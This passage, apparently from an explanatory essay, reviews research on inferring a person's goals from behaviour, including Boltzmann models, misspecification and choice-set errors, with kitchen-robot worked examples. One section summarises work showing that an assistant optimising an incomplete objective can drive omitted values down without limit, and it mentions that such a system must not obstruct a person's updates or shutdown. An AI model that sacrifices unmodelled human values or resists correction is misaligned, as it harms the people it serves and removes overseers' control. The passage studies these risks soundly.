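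Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case Occam's razor would favour the wrong answer. They argue that a reasonable account of a person has to include the exact strength of each bias. For example, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect what they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their case against Occam's razor doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the razor also fails if wanting the kettle and dreading it are equally simple explanations.

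The same problem arises in physics. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and one degenerate split has a "law" that produces the observed history from any start. Physicists can still find useful laws, partly because an experimenter can change the starting conditions and see whether a law still holds. Nobody can swap a person's reward function for another and watch what the planner does with it. An assistant also needs more than predictions, because the hypotheses that a person wants the kettle and that they dread it predict the same moves but call for opposite help.

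### What can break the tie?

People often agree when they judge what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply them. A designer can choose from several such assumptions, but each has drawbacks.

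The simplest way to narrow the possible rewards is to fix the planner, as the Boltzmann model does. With β above zero, better actions are always more likely, which excludes the indifferent and anti-rational planners. Skalse and Abate's result then applies, so the remaining rewards all rank policies the same way as long as the surroundings don't change. That leaves a much smaller set than all possible reward functions. But this works only if people behave as the model assumes, and their mistakes are often systematic rather than random.

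A designer could instead learn the planner from people whose goals are known, for example by asking volunteers to fetch the mug and recording how they do it. Assigning a goal is the closest a designer can get to swapping someone's reward function. This approach requires suitable data, and it assumes that people pursue their own goals the way they pursue assigned ones. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and met significant practical challenges.

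Some researchers explain biases as a good use of limited thinking power, and this explanation could provide a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they point out that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

The robot could also ask the person what they want. But an answer is just another action, and an anti-rational planner fits "I'd like the kettle" as well as it fits a reach for the kettle. To learn from the answer, the robot has to assume that people usually say what they want. Most designers would accept that assumption, but questions take up the person's time, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

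Finally, a designer can restrict the reward functions, for example to those that give points only for having objects in hand. This excludes "make exactly these ten moves", but it also narrows the list again. If the person at the table is doing stretching exercises, the movement itself is the goal, and the list no longer includes it.

### The cost of each candidate

A wide list also takes a lot of computation. To calculate the probability of a move under the Boltzmann model, the assistant needs the value of each available action, which means solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. Suppose a robot describes goals with ten features, such as speed and distance from the hot kettle, and allows five levels of importance for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, reward functions. If planning for each one takes a thousandth of a second, the robot needs about 2.7 hours, and it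 has to start again whenever someone rearranges the table. An eleventh feature would raise the time to more than 13 hours. The robot could evaluate a sample of the candidates instead, but the true goal may not be in the sample.

### Can a list contain everything?

With unlimited computing power, the assistant could include every hypothesis that a computer program can express and make shorter programs more probable, which is a standard choice in theoretical work. Every computable rule that a person might follow would then have a positive prior. But Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the class of all strategies, computable or not, is so large that a useful prior over it usually can't be defined.

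Even a list of all computable hypotheses can omit the truth when the world contains other reasoning agents. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer studied games that repeat forever, in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs. They proved that the players approach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy, if each player's beliefs give the others' real strategies some positive probability, or a grain of truth. It is hard to find a list of strategies that guarantees this, because the best strategy for a player who uses the list must also be on it. Otherwise, the other players would give that strategy no probability.

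Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One version has no set round and defects only if the other player does. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind, so it is already on the list. If we add tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the longer list no longer always contains the best response. A player who has defected may now have reason to cooperate again, because an opponent playing tit for tat would cooperate in return, but no strategy on the list defects first and then returns to cooperating.

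The list of all computable hypotheses has the same problem. No program can do perfect Bayesian reasoning over that list, so the list doesn't include the reasoner itself or a world containing another reasoner like it. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment, which can't be true of two equals who are each part of the other's environment. A principal and an assistant can be in a milder version of this position. A person who slows down to teach a robot chooses actions based on what the robot will infer, so the robot's candidates have to include people who reason about robots.

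Leike and colleagues propose a solution that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above one half?" The program may also consult the oracle, which could create a contradiction. For example, a program could query the oracle about which output it is more likely to give and then give the other. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, which makes both outputs equally likely. If every program can consult the same oracle, the resulting list contains all computable strategies and also the best strategies for reasoners who use the list. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, later wrote that the 2016 paper hadn't fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and supplied a solution.

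Such a list therefore exists in theory. In practice, a program can produce answers that get closer and closer to the oracle's, but it can't calculate how close they are. Everyone involved must also use the same oracle, and there is little reason to expect a person and a robot to do so.

Having the truth on the list may not be enough either. Leike and colleagues describe a game in which one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ. The player who wants a match repeats heads, heads, tails forever. The player who wants a mismatch always plays heads, and so wins only a third of the rounds even though the pattern is obvious. Both players give the truth a positive probability, but neither ever experiments, because each starts out almost certain that changing their routine would be disastrous.

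### How long should the list be?

Suppose the robot's list also includes a teapot, a sugar bowl, a milk jug and a jar, all straight ahead beside the kettle. A person moves the same way towards any of these five objects, so the robot can't tell from the ten moves which one the person wants. In the table, as before, sliding the right object closer saves 5 seconds and sliding the wrong one wastes 10.

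| Candidate set | Belief after ten moves | Robot's action | Effect on a person who wants the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug and plate | 99.6% mug | Slides the mug | Loses 10 seconds |
| Mug, plate and kettle | Over 99.9% kettle | Slides the kettle | Saves 5 seconds |
| Mug, plate and five objects straight ahead | About 20% for each of the five | Waits | No change |

Here it is better to have too many goals than too few. Smitha Milli and colleagues found something similar in 2017, when a robot was more obedient with extra features in its model than with missing ones. But a wide list doesn't guarantee caution. If the designer gives "make exactly these ten moves" the same prior as the kettle goal, the robot becomes almost certain that the person has that goal instead.

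Ambiguity also matters less when one action would help in every case. If the mug is in the way of all five objects, the robot can move it aside without knowing which one the person wants. Skalse and Abate make the more general point that an application can tolerate ambiguity if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same output. A designer can therefore group goals that call for the same help, and save the extra assumptions and questions for goals that call for different help. This keeps the list shorter, but it doesn't supply goals that the designer never thought of, which is one reason to have language models generate candidates.

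## What if the assistant is wrong about how people act?

An assistant can have the right goal on its list and still reject it. Suppose the person at the kitchen table wants the mug and reaches for it while reading a newspaper. They remember the mug being on the right, but someone has since swapped it with the plate. Their hand makes 8 moves right, 1 forward and 1 left. With the same factors as before, the odds are about 1.2 million to 1 in favor of the plate.

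The mistake is in the behavioural model, which assumes that people know where things are. Checking the absolute fit wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the wrong goal fits as well as a correct one normally does. The plate model gives these ten moves a probability of 1 in 596, the same as the kettle model gave the kettle-seeker's moves.

### What the assistant can misjudge

Steinhardt and Evans, in their 2017 post *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe several facts about a person that an assistant can get wrong, including what the person knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an assistant that assumes they knew it was closed infers that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

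An assistant can also misjudge what the person is able to do. If it thinks they could have taken an action that was impossible for them, it may conclude that they prefer not to take it. When the assistant learns from video, it also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reflects the pilot's values. Software that labels actions in video has some answer built in, and more video can't correct it, because video doesn't show the mental processes behind the blow.

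Biases are a third source of error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work and gains R points for finishing the paper, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. A rational person would do the work on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. Alice does it on the last possible day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

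Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on Alice's choices with two behavioural models. The first assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, this model assigns a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she finally does the work, the estimate of R, the paper's value to her, returns to roughly where it started, because the model now explains all nine days as very noisy behaviour. The second model allows for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to immediate outcomes, so that tomorrow always looks like a better day to start. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

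Finally, an assistant can miss a long-term plan. It is more likely to have short records of many people than a long record of one, and long records have gaps. A web company may log a student reading course notes every night but have no record of the exam the student was preparing for.

### Good prediction, wrong goal

In an earlier post, Steinhardt argued that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe, but that this accuracy is weak evidence that a model has the right values for its hidden variables. In IRL, the reward function is a hidden variable. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a few small errors would make it less accurate than the first.

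Bayes' rule can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" hypothesis gives a boring day a probability of 0.995, which leaves 0.005 for what happens on day 100. The hypothesis with the right goal loses to this one if it gives what the person actually does each day a probability below about 0.944.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of the work would reveal the goal. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam studies differently from one who simply likes reading, so the right hypothesis should predict the details better. They reply that a model closer to the real mechanism doesn't always predict better. At the time, the models that best predicted the next word of a text treated language as a plain sequence and outperformed models built around grammatical trees, even though sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory. This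 example shows that a less realistic model can predict better, but it comes from another field and is weak evidence of how often that would happen with human goals.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in a behavioural model leave the inferred reward intact, assuming unlimited data. Let f be the model that the assistant assumes and g the way the person really acts. Each turns a reward function into a policy. A person with the true reward R* follows the policy g(R*), and the assistant settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The designer chooses which rewards count as equivalent. The model f is then robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

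- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The assistant therefore always ends up with a reward equivalent to the true one.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent. The assistant would therefore also succeed if its model were correct.
- f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the assistant never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
- f and g are different, since otherwise the model has no error.

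Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence. Two rewards are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The paper proves that two rewards are equivalent in the stronger sense if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution, multiplication by a positive number, or some combination of these.

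The results cover the optimal model, the Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model. In the last of these, a person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, and the weight α sets the size of the bonus.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
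| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong α |

The Boltzmann model does fairly well on the weaker test even when people's mistakes are systematic, as long as the best action is still the most common one in every state. The newspaper reader breaks this condition because they mostly move right when the best move towards the mug is left. Alice breaks it too, by waiting on days when working would be better.

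A wrong β is harmless here because the assistant can make up for the error by inferring larger or smaller rewards. The robot at the kitchen table has two goals with fixed values and can't do this, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions, even on the weaker test. The 2023 paper's standard is strict because it requires the optimal policies to be exactly the same. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work.

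### Do small errors stay small?

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of asking whether they are equivalent. A distance of 1 means that the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, and about 0.5 means that they are unrelated. If the assistant is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the effects of actions, then under any of the three models, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one.

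To see why, suppose the spot beside the mug in the earlier example has a potential of 1,000 and the person's discount factor is 0.90. As before, the 900 extra points for arriving cancel the discounted loss for leaving. If the assistant uses 0.89 instead, the loss shrinks to 890, and a visit appears to be worth 10 extra points. The assistant now values a visit differently with and without the shaping, but the person behaves the same way under both rewards, so the assistant must be wrong about at least one of them. The difference grows with the potential and has no upper limit. With a potential of 10, it would be only 0.1 points.

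Skalse and Abate give an example in which the assistant is wrong about the effects of actions. A person on a slippery grid who tries to step right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these moves, and another takes away 1 point for moving straight right but gives 2 points for either diagonal move. Both average 1 point, so the person tries to go right in either case. An assistant that thinks the floor isn't slippery expects only the straight move, which earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second.

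Skalse and Abate's third result concerns small errors in the predicted behaviour itself. Suppose a person who barely prefers the mug moves left 34% of the time, and forward and right 33% each. A person who barely prefers the plate moves right 34% of the time, and forward and left 33% each. An assistant whose behavioural model is wrong by one percentage point can mistake one person for the other, although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate proved that this problem affects every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because potential shaping can make a reward larger without strengthening the preference.

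This last result is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance ignores how much the person cares. A person who barely prefers the mug loses little if the robot brings the plate. However, near-random behaviour can also come from someone who cares a great deal but acts carelessly, and the robot can't tell the two cases apart from the moves alone.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they also began with a bad case. When actions can vary continuously, any set of observed actions could come from a person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and people with a higher reward parameter θ prefer higher numbers. The person picks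 1, so the robot infers that θ is close to 1. But θ could be close to 0 if people with a low θ also overrate a tiny range of numbers around 1.

A person would have to be biased towards exactly the actions that the robot observed, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely. They then prove a bound that rules out such cases:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) · average KL divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's real behaviour differs from the assumed model, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on θ. With c equal to 2, a divergence of 0.01 nats allows a typical error of up to 0.1 in θ. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing this limit to 0.01 requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

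The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, because moving up is best when θ is low or high but not in between.

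They also show that if rewards have a fixed maximum size, the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because Skalse and Abate's distance depends only on how rewards rank policies, so scaling two rewards down to fit under a maximum leaves it unchanged. The bound is very loose. For three actions, rewards of at most 1 point, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it allows a divergence of about 5.5 nats, six times the divergence between the kettle-seeker's behaviour and the mug model.

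The errors were much smaller in Hong and colleagues' experiments. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or put too little weight on later rewards. The error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally as their behaviour moved away from the assumed model. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's location from the program's behaviour. The estimate improved steadily as they moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation.

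This is good evidence that a better behavioural model can give a better estimate, at least when the robot has only one number to infer and the true value is in its range. It doesn't show how accurate the model needs to be when people's goals are more varied. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors and that better models reduce them.

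Skalse and Abate criticise the bound because it assumes that only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true, and because it measures distance by the difference in parameters. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for the mug is very close to a reward of −0.01, but the two imply opposite preferences. Their own definition of robustness, however, describes the worst case, so a single strange pair of rewards is enough to violate it. They suggest that restricting the possible rewards could remove such pairs, as long as the true reward stays in the set. An assistant with a short list of sensible goals is therefore less vulnerable to errors in its behavioural model, but its list is more likely to omit the person's real goal.

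### Wrong about the options

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies in detail the error of misjudging which options a person was choosing between. A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives, and the assistant has to guess what those were. In the paper's example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

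The error can lead a robot to infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person reaching across the kitchen table has only two routes, one that brushes the hot kettle twice and one that brushes it three times, and they take the first. The robot has to infer whether the person likes touching the kettle (+1 point per brush) or dislikes it (−1 point per brush). It starts with even odds and uses the Boltzmann model with β = 1.

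| Brushes on the routes the robot thinks were possible | Belief after seeing two brushes |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 (correct) | 73% that they dislike the heat |
| 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 73% that they like the heat |
| 0, 1 or 2 | 88% that they like the heat |

A robot whose own arm can reach over the kettle might easily make either mistake. In the last row, the person picks the worst option on the robot's list for someone who dislikes heat, so the robot concludes that they wanted to touch the kettle.

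Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes, each labelled with a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option was available to the person (A) or the robot only assumed it was (B). The number shows how the options the robot assumed relate to those the person had. They leave out cases where the person picks something the robot thought impossible, because the robot could then recognise its mistake.

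The experiments tested each class 24 times in simulated grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route among their options, and the robot inferred how the person felt about lava and long routes. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options, so negative regret means the error helped.

| Class | Best option | Robot's assumed options | Average regret |
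|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Open to the person | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| A2 | Open to the person | All of the person's and more | −0.04 |
| A3 | Open to the person | Some of the person's and some others | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only on the robot's list | All of the person's and more | 0.228 |
| B3 | Only on the robot's list | Some of the person's and some others | 2.059 |

B3 is by far the worst class, and the last row of the kettle example belongs to it. The average regret of 2.059 comes mostly from a few extreme cases, the worst of which reached 24.7. The median was zero in every class because the robot's belief often wasn't wrong enough to change its route.

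The A1 and A2 results are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either set of options, swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. The expected regret is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely. But a real robot might consistently imagine too few options, and then nothing would offset its losses.

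In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot also considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. Because of that extra route, the robot badly misjudged the person's preferences, with a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume people have many options, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The advice is tentative because they tested mostly random sets of options rather than ones based on real human limits. In the kettle example, the longer list makes the robot less sure that the person likes the heat, but it still infers the opposite of their actual preference.

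## When does a wrong belief about the goal do harm?

A wrong belief does the person no harm until the assistant acts on it. Suppose that fetching the right object gains the person at the kitchen table 10 points, fetching the wrong one loses them 20, and waiting leaves their score unchanged. A mistake still loses twice as much as a success gains, so the robot acts, as before, when p, the probability it assigns to the mug, is above two thirds.

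The person now reaches for the kettle, which isn't on the list. Each forward move doubles the robot's odds that the goal is the mug. After one move, p is two thirds and the expected gain from fetching the mug is zero. After two moves, p is 0.8, so the robot expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points and fetches the mug, but the person loses 20 points because they wanted the kettle.

### Raising the threshold

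A designer who worries about mistakes can raise the robot's penalty for them. If a success gains 10 points and a mistake loses L points, the robot acts once the odds for the mug exceed L/10.

| Cost of a mistake (L) | Belief needed | Forward moves before the robot acts | Share of missing goals at which a near-certain robot breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 200 | 95.2% | 5 | 1 in 21 |
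| 2,000 | 99.5% | 8 | 1 in 201 |
| 20,000 | 99.95% | 11 | 1 in 2,001 |

Raising the penalty for mistakes a thousandfold delays the robot by only nine forward moves, because each move doubles the odds. The delay protects a person who wants the plate, since their moves would soon reverse the odds. A person who wants the kettle still gets the wrong object, a little later.

The last column is for a robot that is almost certain of its choice and is right whenever the true goal is on the list. If the true goal is missing in a fraction m of the cases where the robot acts, its average result is 10(1 − m) − L · m, which is positive only when m is below 10/(10 + L). When L is 20, the robot still does more good than harm if the goal is missing in a quarter of those cases. When L is 20,000, the average is negative even if the goal is missing in only one case in a thousand. The posterior doesn't include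 an estimate of m, so a designer has to get one from somewhere else.

### Predicting one goal and then helping

Many shared-autonomy systems work in two stages. They predict a single goal, then help with that goal if the prediction is confident enough. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, study how such a system should combine the person's commands with its own, a choice they call arbitration. In policy blending, the machine's motion is a weighted average:

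motion = (1 − α) · U + α · P

U is the person's command, P is what the robot would do to reach the predicted goal, and α (alpha) sets how strongly the robot helps, from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the robot has full control).

Suppose the person pushes the joystick fully forward, commanding 10 cm a second, while the robot commands the same speed to the left, towards the mug. With α at 0.3, the gripper moves forward at 7 cm a second and left at 3. The person can cancel the leftward drift by pushing the joystick partly to the right. With α at 0.8, the gripper moves forward at 2 cm a second and left at 8, and even a full push to the right leaves it moving left at 6. When α is above one half, the person can't fully cancel the robot's motion in the wrong direction.

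Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether users prefer manual or more automatic control. One possible reason is that users welcome strong help when the prediction is right but find it a nuisance when it is wrong. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, which uses the same framework, describes a user study that varied the type of arbitration, whether the prediction was correct, and how hard the task was, and examined both users' performance and their preferences. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their own user study that the right amount of help depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on who the user is.

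Tying α to confidence makes sense when the person's goal is on the list, because the robot helps weakly while it is likely to be wrong and strongly once it is likely to be right. When the goal is missing from the list, the same rule can make the robot help most strongly toward a wrong goal. If the robot uses its posterior as α, α is 0.8 after two forward moves and 0.996 after the ten moves of the earlier example, at which point the joystick has almost no effect. A later user trial compared this kind of assistance with a robot that returns control when the person's task is unfamiliar.

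### Averaging over the whole list

The alternative is to help before settling on a goal, using Fern and colleagues' rule of taking the action with the best average result across all the candidate goals.

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a principal's goal from their instructions as well as their actions. CLIPS assumes that the principal has a joint plan for both parties and sometimes mentions part of it. A language model estimates how probable the principal's words would be under each possible plan, and CLIPS combines this with the probability of their actions. In one puzzle with two red doors, the principal asks for a red door to be unlocked. CLIPS opens the one that leads to both a blue and a green gem, since it would help with either goal.

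The researchers tested CLIPS with a simulated principal on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four possible gems, and on 25 household problems. In the puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. A version that ignored the principal's words gave it 0.31, and that version's plans took 1.68 times as many steps. A hundred people also judged 15 puzzles each, and their average ratings correlated with CLIPS's goal probabilities at 0.93. The results are strong evidence that averaging works when the assistant knows every possible goal, as it did in all of these tests.

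Suppose the kettle on the kitchen table blocks the way to both the mug and the plate. The robot can now also move the kettle aside, which is worth 3 points to a person who wants either listed object.

| Robot's action | Person wants the mug | Person wants the plate | Person wants the kettle (not on the list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mug | +10 | −20 | −20 |
| Fetch the plate | −20 | +10 | −20 |
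| Move the kettle aside | +3 | +3 | −20 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At even odds, fetching either object loses 5 points on average, while moving the kettle gains 3. A robot that chooses the highest average score therefore moves the kettle before the person has acted. If the list of candidate goals is complete, this is a safe gain that a robot waiting for a confident prediction would miss. But if the person wants the kettle, the robot takes it away at the worst time, before seeing any evidence of what they want.

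The robot calculated no risk because both listed goals favoured the same action. An action that every listed goal favours is safe only for people whose goal is on the list. If the list had included the kettle and all the goals had been equally likely, moving the kettle would have lost nearly 5 points on average, and waiting would have been best. Hedging can still happen to help someone whose goal is missing. For example, clearing away a newspaper that covers half the table would help someone who wants the kettle just as much as someone who wants the mug.

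### Leaving out something the person values

So far the robot has made one mistake and stopped. When an assistant pursues an objective for a long time, leaving something out of that objective can do more damage. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a robot whose objective includes only some of the things a person values. The robot is right about everything it was told, but the person's full reward function is not among its candidate goals.

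In this model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the person is better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so at some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's objective covers only some of the L attributes, and the robot pursues it as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still lower it to raise one that the objective rewards.

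That alone needn't be bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u to the person form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

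Under these conditions, for any utility level u, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility down to u or lower if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough for that u. This holds whichever attributes the designer included and however the robot optimises. Without the first condition, the result fails for at least one incomplete objective.

Suppose a kitchen robot's objective rewards only speed, but the person also values care. The first extra point of speed reduces care by half a point, and each further point reduces it by twice as much as the one before.

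| Speed | Care | Total value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −511.5 | −501.5 |

The robot helps at first, which might reassure anyone who tested it only briefly. If the cups were plastic and carelessness could never lose the person more than 1.5 points, the robot would have to stop at a speed of 2, and the person would still be half a point ahead. Without that limit, the person could lose any number of points.

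Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a larger example, a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for limited attention and screen space. The designers are eventually worse off than at the start, whichever two of the four the system optimises.

The theorem describes what happens eventually, but not how long it takes. It also assumes that the robot can keep giving up things its objective leaves out to get more of what the objective includes. It therefore doesn't apply to a robot that slides one mug across a table and stops, but it is a serious warning about an assistant that runs unattended for months with control over many things.

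Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several remedies, also assuming that the person's utility is concave (gains bring diminishing returns) and the resource limit is convex. In one, the robot keeps every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting level, so any gain on the objective also benefits the person. But nobody has a full list of what the robot should leave alone.

The person could instead update the objective at regular intervals. Updates alone aren't enough, because in the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of something valuable for a tiny gain before the first update. The person's safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. Updates do work if the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only as far as its objective requires. The person tells it to pursue whatever currently brings them the most value for the resources it uses, and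 changes the instruction when that changes. In the kitchen example, they would stop the robot at a speed of about 1.5, where the value of a little more speed equals the value of the care lost.

The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to keep up, and must not obstruct the updates. If the robot combines both remedies, the person can guide it to the best possible state by choosing which attributes it may trade at each step. All of this requires that the person knows what they value most at the moment and can put it into an objective. Those are strong assumptions, since a designer usually leaves something out because they didn't think of it or couldn't measure it.

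### How wrong help changes the evidence

People react when a robot gives them the wrong help, and the robot treats their reactions as evidence about the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa list this loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for a robot that shares control.

Suppose the robot starts pulling the gripper left after two forward moves, when the odds for the mug are 4 to 1. The person resists with two pushes to the right. Each divides the odds by 8, so they are now 16 to 1 for the plate, and the robot starts pulling right. The person pushes left twice, which brings the odds back to about 3 to 1 for the mug. The robot can only interpret a correction as evidence for the other object, so after four corrections it is helping with the same wrong goal as when they began.

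If the person gives up instead and reaches left to accept the mug, the robot's odds that the mug was the goal rise from 4:1 to 28:1. The robot's mistake has led the person to act in a way that seems to confirm it. A company that reviewed the record afterwards would also see that the robot predicted the mug, offered it and had it accepted, which would look like a correct prediction.

An assistant can avoid one form of this problem by not treating its own actions as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that hasn't moved yet, treats its own inaction as part of the joint plan, and concludes that the principal must have a goal that requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates only on the principal's actions and words, and treats its own actions as outside interventions. This removes the direct error, but the principal's next action may still be a response to bad help. The experiments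 didn't test how such responses affect inference, because CLIPS stopped updating its beliefs before it started helping.

### When the person changes their mind

A person who suddenly behaves differently may be resisting the robot, or may now want something else. If the robot assumes the goal never changes, it adapts very slowly. In the first example, after the person seeking the mug had made ten moves, the odds for the mug were about 412,000 to 1. If that person then wanted the plate instead, they would have to move right seven times before the robot favoured it.

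A common fix is to assume a small chance that the person's goal changes before each move. If that chance is 10%, the robot can be at most 90% sure of the mug just before it sees the next move. After the person has made a few moves to the left, two moves to the right are enough to make the robot about 89% sure of the plate.

Allowing for people to change their minds helps less when the true goal is not among the candidates, because the robot's model includes only switches between the mug and the plate. If a person who wants the kettle keeps moving forward, the robot's belief in the mug levels off at about 0.90 instead of approaching 1. That belief still passes two thirds after two moves, so the robot fetches the mug just as early as before.

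Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, detect changes of goal more directly in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 recipes. The robot keeps several subsets of the person's past actions that might belong to the current recipe. If no subset fits any recipe it knows how to follow, it infers that the person has switched. It then looks for earlier steps that would also suit a new recipe, such as chopping vegetables, which can go into a salad or a stew. It also chooses helpful actions that leave the person with steps that reveal more about which recipe they are making.

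In simulations of all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes, the method settled on the new recipe sooner after a switch and wasted fewer steps than an earlier method by Jain and Argall, which allows for a chance of change at each step. This was also true when the simulated person made a mistake on 10% of their steps. A demonstration on a real robot, with one of the researchers as the cook, was consistent with these results but is only a single case.

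The person's new goal was always another recipe on the list. When no known recipe fits, the robot detects the poor absolute fit that a missing goal produces, but interprets it as a switch to another listed recipe. Someone inventing a dish would look to it like a cook who keeps changing their mind. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a predefined set of goals, and they hope to remove that requirement.

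### What makes a mistake cheap or expensive

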